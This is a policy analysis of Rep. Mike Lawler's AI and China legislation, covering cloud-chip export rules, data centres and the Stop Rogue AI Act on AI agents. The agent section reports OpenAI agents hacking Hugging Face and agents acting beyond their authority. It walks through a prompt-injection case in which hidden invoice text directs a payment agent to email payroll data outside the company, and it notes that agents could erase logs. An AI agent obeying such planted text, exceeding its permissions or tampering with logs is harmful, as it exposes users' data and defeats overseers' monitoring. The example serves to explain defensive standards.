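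The Chinese company might avoid the end-use control by renting fewer chips for longer, because the limit applies to computing speed, not total computing. With 750 H100s, it would use 11,868,000 TPP, just under the limit, and finish the same job in 120 days instead of 90. It would do better to look in a country such as Japan, where the destination does not trigger a licence requirement for the chips. It could also divide its work between unconnected data centres, though that would make it harder to train a single large model.

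This might not work if other Chinese companies use the same data centre. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for both "an entity" and "companies", which leaves some doubt about whether each Chinese customer gets its own allowance. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the computing power.

Putting the 1,000 chips in Virginia would probably avoid the rule, because renting them out from there still involves no export, reexport or transfer abroad. BIS describes the rule's targets as "overseas data centers".

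| Case | Rule of November 2026 | Lawler's bill, if Commerce found a serious risk and wrote a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new H100s go to Malaysia for a Chinese customer | Supplier needs a licence | Operator could need one for the rental too |
| 1,000 H100s already in Malaysia get a Chinese customer | Operator needs a licence for the change of use | Operator could need one for the rental itself |
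| 750 H100s already in Japan serve one Chinese customer | Probably no licence | Commerce could set a lower limit |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia serve a Chinese customer | Apparently no licence | Provider could need a licence |
| A Chinese customer uses American design software online | Not covered | Provider could need a licence |

### What the bill would still add

The rule weakens one of the main arguments for the bill. Senator McCormick and FDD Action had both said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this kind of access, but five months after FDD Action's endorsement BIS was requiring one, by regulating the chip and the company that holds it. Lawler's bill would let Commerce regulate the access directly, without having to find an export or a change of use. The bill would therefore cover American data centres, which matter because so many advanced chips are in the United States.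 It could also cover software and other items besides chips.

The legal basis of the rule is strongest for new shipments. ECRA plainly allows export licences, and BIS has long attached conditions to them about how the buyer will use an item. Chips already abroad are a harder case. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, which gives BIS a reasonable argument that an operator needs a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer. But the operator could answer that it still owns the chips and still uses them to run a data centre.

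BIS has a weaker legal case against rentals that began before the rule. Its 2009 letter had put the sale of computing power outside the EAR, and a data centre that keeps an old customer has arguably changed nothing. This may be why BIS threatened such data centres with future export restrictions instead of stating that they would break the law on the ninety-first day. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it. The bill would remove most of this uncertainty for future rentals.

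A company that sued could also quote the bill's supporters and argue that the House would not have voted to grant BIS a power it already had. This argument would probably not succeed alone, because courts usually give little weight to what later legislators think an earlier law means, and the sponsors were talking about access itself. Suing would be difficult in any case, because ECRA let Commerce skip the usual advance notice and comment and also exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. A challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

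On the day BIS filed the rule, Moolenaar called it "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but he did not mention the bill he had cosponsored. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Trump had just left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce.

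A future deal with China could lead the administration to withdraw the rule or to grant licences freely, and Lawler's bill would not prevent either.

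## Lawler's other positions on AI and China, 2023 to 2026

Lawler's known record on AI outside the Remote Access Security Act is short and comes mostly from 2025 and 2026. The earliest clear item is his vote for the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and budget bill, which passed the House on 22 May 2025. That version would have stopped states and towns from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy, and two days later Lawler voted for the bill without it.

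Neither vote is much evidence of his view of the moratorium, which was a small part of a very large bill. Lawler cared about the tax provisions, especially a higher cap on the deduction for state and local taxes, a major issue in the New York suburbs. KYMA's *New York congressman on reelection campaign and AI legislation* (2026) quotes an interview from two days before the 2026 election in which he was still citing them as achievements.

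The moratorium came up again during Lawler's re-election campaign. The liberal advocacy group Center for American Progress Action argued in *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* that it would have prevented towns from restricting AI data centres. That is debatable, since a town could have answered that its zoning rules regulate buildings, not AI. In a television clip, Grabien's *Rep. Lawler on Data Centers*, Lawler apparently responds to this charge, saying that "the final bill did not include that provision" and that he has always supported local control of zoning. He was right about the final bill, but he had voted for an earlier version that contained the provision, which the Senate then removed.

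### Chip sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule implementing this. On 21 January, nine days after the House passed Lawler's bill, the Foreign Affairs Committee took up the AI Overwatch Act, which its chairman, Brian Mast, had introduced in December. The act would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), it also included a two-year ban on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) adds that the bill would write into law some security requirements from Commerce's H200 rule.

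The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting "present". Axios names those three members, and Lawler is not among them, so he either voted yes or missed the vote. The committee had 52 members the previous spring. If that number had not changed, 42 members voted yes and seven were absent, so Lawler probably voted yes.

This vote was harder for a Republican than one on Lawler's own bill. Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would give the administration a new power without requiring it to use that power, while Mast's bill would limit what the administration could sell. Roll Call (2026) reported that a prominent White House figure opposed Mast's bill. Rich McCormick, an original cosponsor of Lawler's bill, was one of the two members who voted no on Mast's. At the same meeting, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a separate bill commissioning a report on China's AI capabilities.

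Lawler's view of the H200 sales themselves is unclear. He came closest to stating one in a later interview about data centres, when he said he did not want American companies "cooperating with China" on AI. Selling advanced chips to Chinese companies might count as cooperation, but he did not mention Nvidia, and the remark could equally have been about joint research. His position on proposals to track chips after export is also unclear.

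### Elections and data centres

Lawler's next public work on AI was about the midterm elections. On 13 May 2026 he and Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat behind the Cloud Security Act, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X Corp. They asked what the companies were doing about political bias and misinformation in their language models, and about the reliability of the sources those models use. *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (Rep. Mike Lawler's office, 2026) quotes their prediction that AI would "play a defining role in this election cycle".

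In July the two men wrote to the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Election Commission and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks. *Lawler, Gottheimer Urge Federal Agencies to Coordinate Against AI Threats* (2026), published by Lawler's office, says the letter asked the agencies to work together on AI threats to the elections. The letters could not compel a company or an agency to act, so they show what Lawler thought worth raising more than what he would have required.

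Data centres became a bigger issue for Lawler. In July 2026 New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres because of their effect on the electrical grid. Lawler called it an "outright ban" that would only hurt the state's economy. In the interview, excerpted in Grabien's *Rep. Mike Lawler on Data Centers*, he accepted that his constituents had real concerns about energy and water but blamed high electricity prices on Hochul, saying she had shut down nuclear power. In fact the Indian Point nuclear plant, in the Hudson Valley, closed in April 2021, four months before she became governor.

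Lawler then turned to China, saying the United States was in a race over AI and quantum computing. He said IBM had its headquarters and a quantum research facility in his district, and that regulation had to keep AI companies from moving abroad. He added that Pentagon officials he had met that week shared the concern. This was an argument for building data centres in the United States, and arguably in New York.

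By September his campaign was making nearly the opposite case, with an advertisement attacking his Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, for consulting for AI companies and for saying "we need data centers" at a candidate forum. Vielkind (2026) reports in *How attacking data centers became smart politics for the left and right* that Conley replied that several data centres had come to the district since Lawler's election in 2022, and that she favoured rules to stop them from raising local electricity bills.

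Lawler spoke approvingly of moratoriums in East Fishkill and Orangetown, two towns in his district, and said he supported legislation requiring data-centre companies to help build the power generation they need. This reconciles some of his positions, because someone can consistently believe that a town may refuse a data centre but that the governor should not refuse them for the whole state. The advertisement is much harder to reconcile with the interview, because Lawler had warned that stopping data centres would damage the economy and help China. A simple explanation is that polls, as Vielkind notes, showed voters of all parties were worried about data centres and about AI itself.

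### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Lawler's most substantial work on AI apart from cloud access is the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill about AI agents. These programs use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as sending email or changing files, with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents also took unauthorised actions in other tests. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) presented the bill as a response to these incidents.

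Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill through Axios on 3 September. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives 9 September as the date they introduced it. (An endorsement in the same release calls it the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", so the sponsors may have changed the title late.)

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, one year from enactment to publish standards for using agents securely. An organisation following them would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent on its systems. It would verify who built and operates each agent, watch what the agents do, and be able to block one at any time. It would also keep tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to the Axios article,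 which Rep. Mike Lawler's office reposted in full.

Suppose an engineering company uses accounting software that comes with an agent for paying invoices. An attacker sends an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to email the payroll file to an outside address. In this attack, called "prompt injection", the agent follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as information. The company's security staff might not know that the software contains an agent unless they have an inventory of agents. The inventory could also show them that the agent can open the payroll file, which it does not need for paying invoices. Monitoring could flag the unusual email, and the staff could cut off the agent's access.

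The log would then help them find the invoice that caused the problem. It has to be tamper-proof because an agent that can change files might otherwise erase the evidence, either on an attacker's instructions or by mistake. A common method is to store in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which makes the change easy to detect.

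Most organisations could ignore the standards, but federal agencies and companies that want federal contracts might have to follow them. Axios wrote that the bill "would push for" contractors bidding for new deals to meet the standards, while Gottheimer's office wrote that it "requires" contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. NIST would also work with CISA to get civilian agencies to apply the standards. If the engineering company wanted a new contract to design a federal courthouse, it would have a strong reason to comply. Its software supplier might then offer the same controls to all its customers, because maintaining one product costs less than maintaining two.

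Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy, Infoblox and two AI policy groups endorsed the bill. The three companies have a commercial interest in it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, and Infoblox praised the bill for favouring standards built on the domain name system, the internet's address book, which is central to its business and GoDaddy's. The companies' endorsements are therefore weaker evidence that the standards would work, though the standards may still be a good idea.

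The bill also fits the Hugging Face incident less well than its title suggests. A company's list of its own agents will not include one that breaks in from outside, although better monitoring might catch it. The standards would help more at the developer running the test, which could watch its agent and shut it off. But a developer that did not want new federal contracts could decline to adopt the standards. The bill's sponsors did not propose any rules on how developers train models or which models they may release. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had gone much further in July with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the department considered too dangerous.

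A week after the agent bill was introduced, most members were leaving Washington until after the November election, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that there was no consensus on AI rules and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and Trump signs it.

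### China and the behaviour of AI systems

Competition with China dominates Lawler's work on chips and was his main national argument for data centres. Speaker Mike Johnson argued similarly in September 2026 against any moratorium on AI development, which he said would make the United States lose its edge. Lawler was more open to regulation, as long as it did not drive companies abroad. But competition with China does not explain his letters about the elections, which were mostly about American companies and voters, or the agent bill, which would apply to agents regardless of who built them.

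The agent bill does partly address how AI systems behave, since its standards would cover agents "behaving outside their approved limits", which can happen without an attacker. Lawler's statement was more restrained than Gottheimer's. Gottheimer spoke of agents "running loose in our networks" and called them "a five-alarm security risk". Lawler emphasized accountability, saying the government needed to know what agents are, what they can access and "who is responsible for them", and that the country could still enjoy the benefits of AI. He did not mention Hugging Face.

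Lawler had sponsored language about AI escaping human control once before, in the September 2024 version of the Remote Access Security Act. But that wording came from President Biden's order, and Lawler dropped it the next year, so his 2026 statement is better evidence of his own views.

The September statement still falls well short of a position on catastrophic risk. Lawler did not mention human extinction or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He did not discuss either topic in the data-centre clips, or AI's effect on jobs. The omission from the September statement should not count for much, because the industry warnings that alarmed Congress mostly came the following week.

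### Defeat in November 2026

A week before the election, voters in the district were still debating the candidates' positions on data centres, nuclear power and AI, according to *As Election Day Nears, a Key House Race Remains in Flux* (Carbonez, 2026). On 3 November Lawler conceded to Conley, a combat veteran who had worked on national security in the Biden administration. There is little reason to think AI decided the race. CBS News' *Lawler defeated in New York battleground district* notes that Kamala Harris had carried the district in 2024, and *Lawler swept out by Conley, on a blue wave* (Facciola, 2026) describes the result as part of a very good night for Democrats across the state.

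Lawler can vote and promote his bills until his term ends on 3 January 2027. By his own count, he had seen 17 bills signed into law by the election, but neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the Stop Rogue AI Act was among them. Both will lapse when this Congress ends unless they are enacted first. Lawler could have reintroduced them had he won, but Conley does not inherit them.

The agent bill may be easier to revive, because Gottheimer could reintroduce it with another Republican. Lawler was the lead sponsor of both House versions of the Remote Access Security Act, so that bill needs a new House sponsor. Its lead Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, have terms running well beyond January. Lawler does not appear to have commented publicly on the remote-access rule that Commerce announced twelve days after his defeat.
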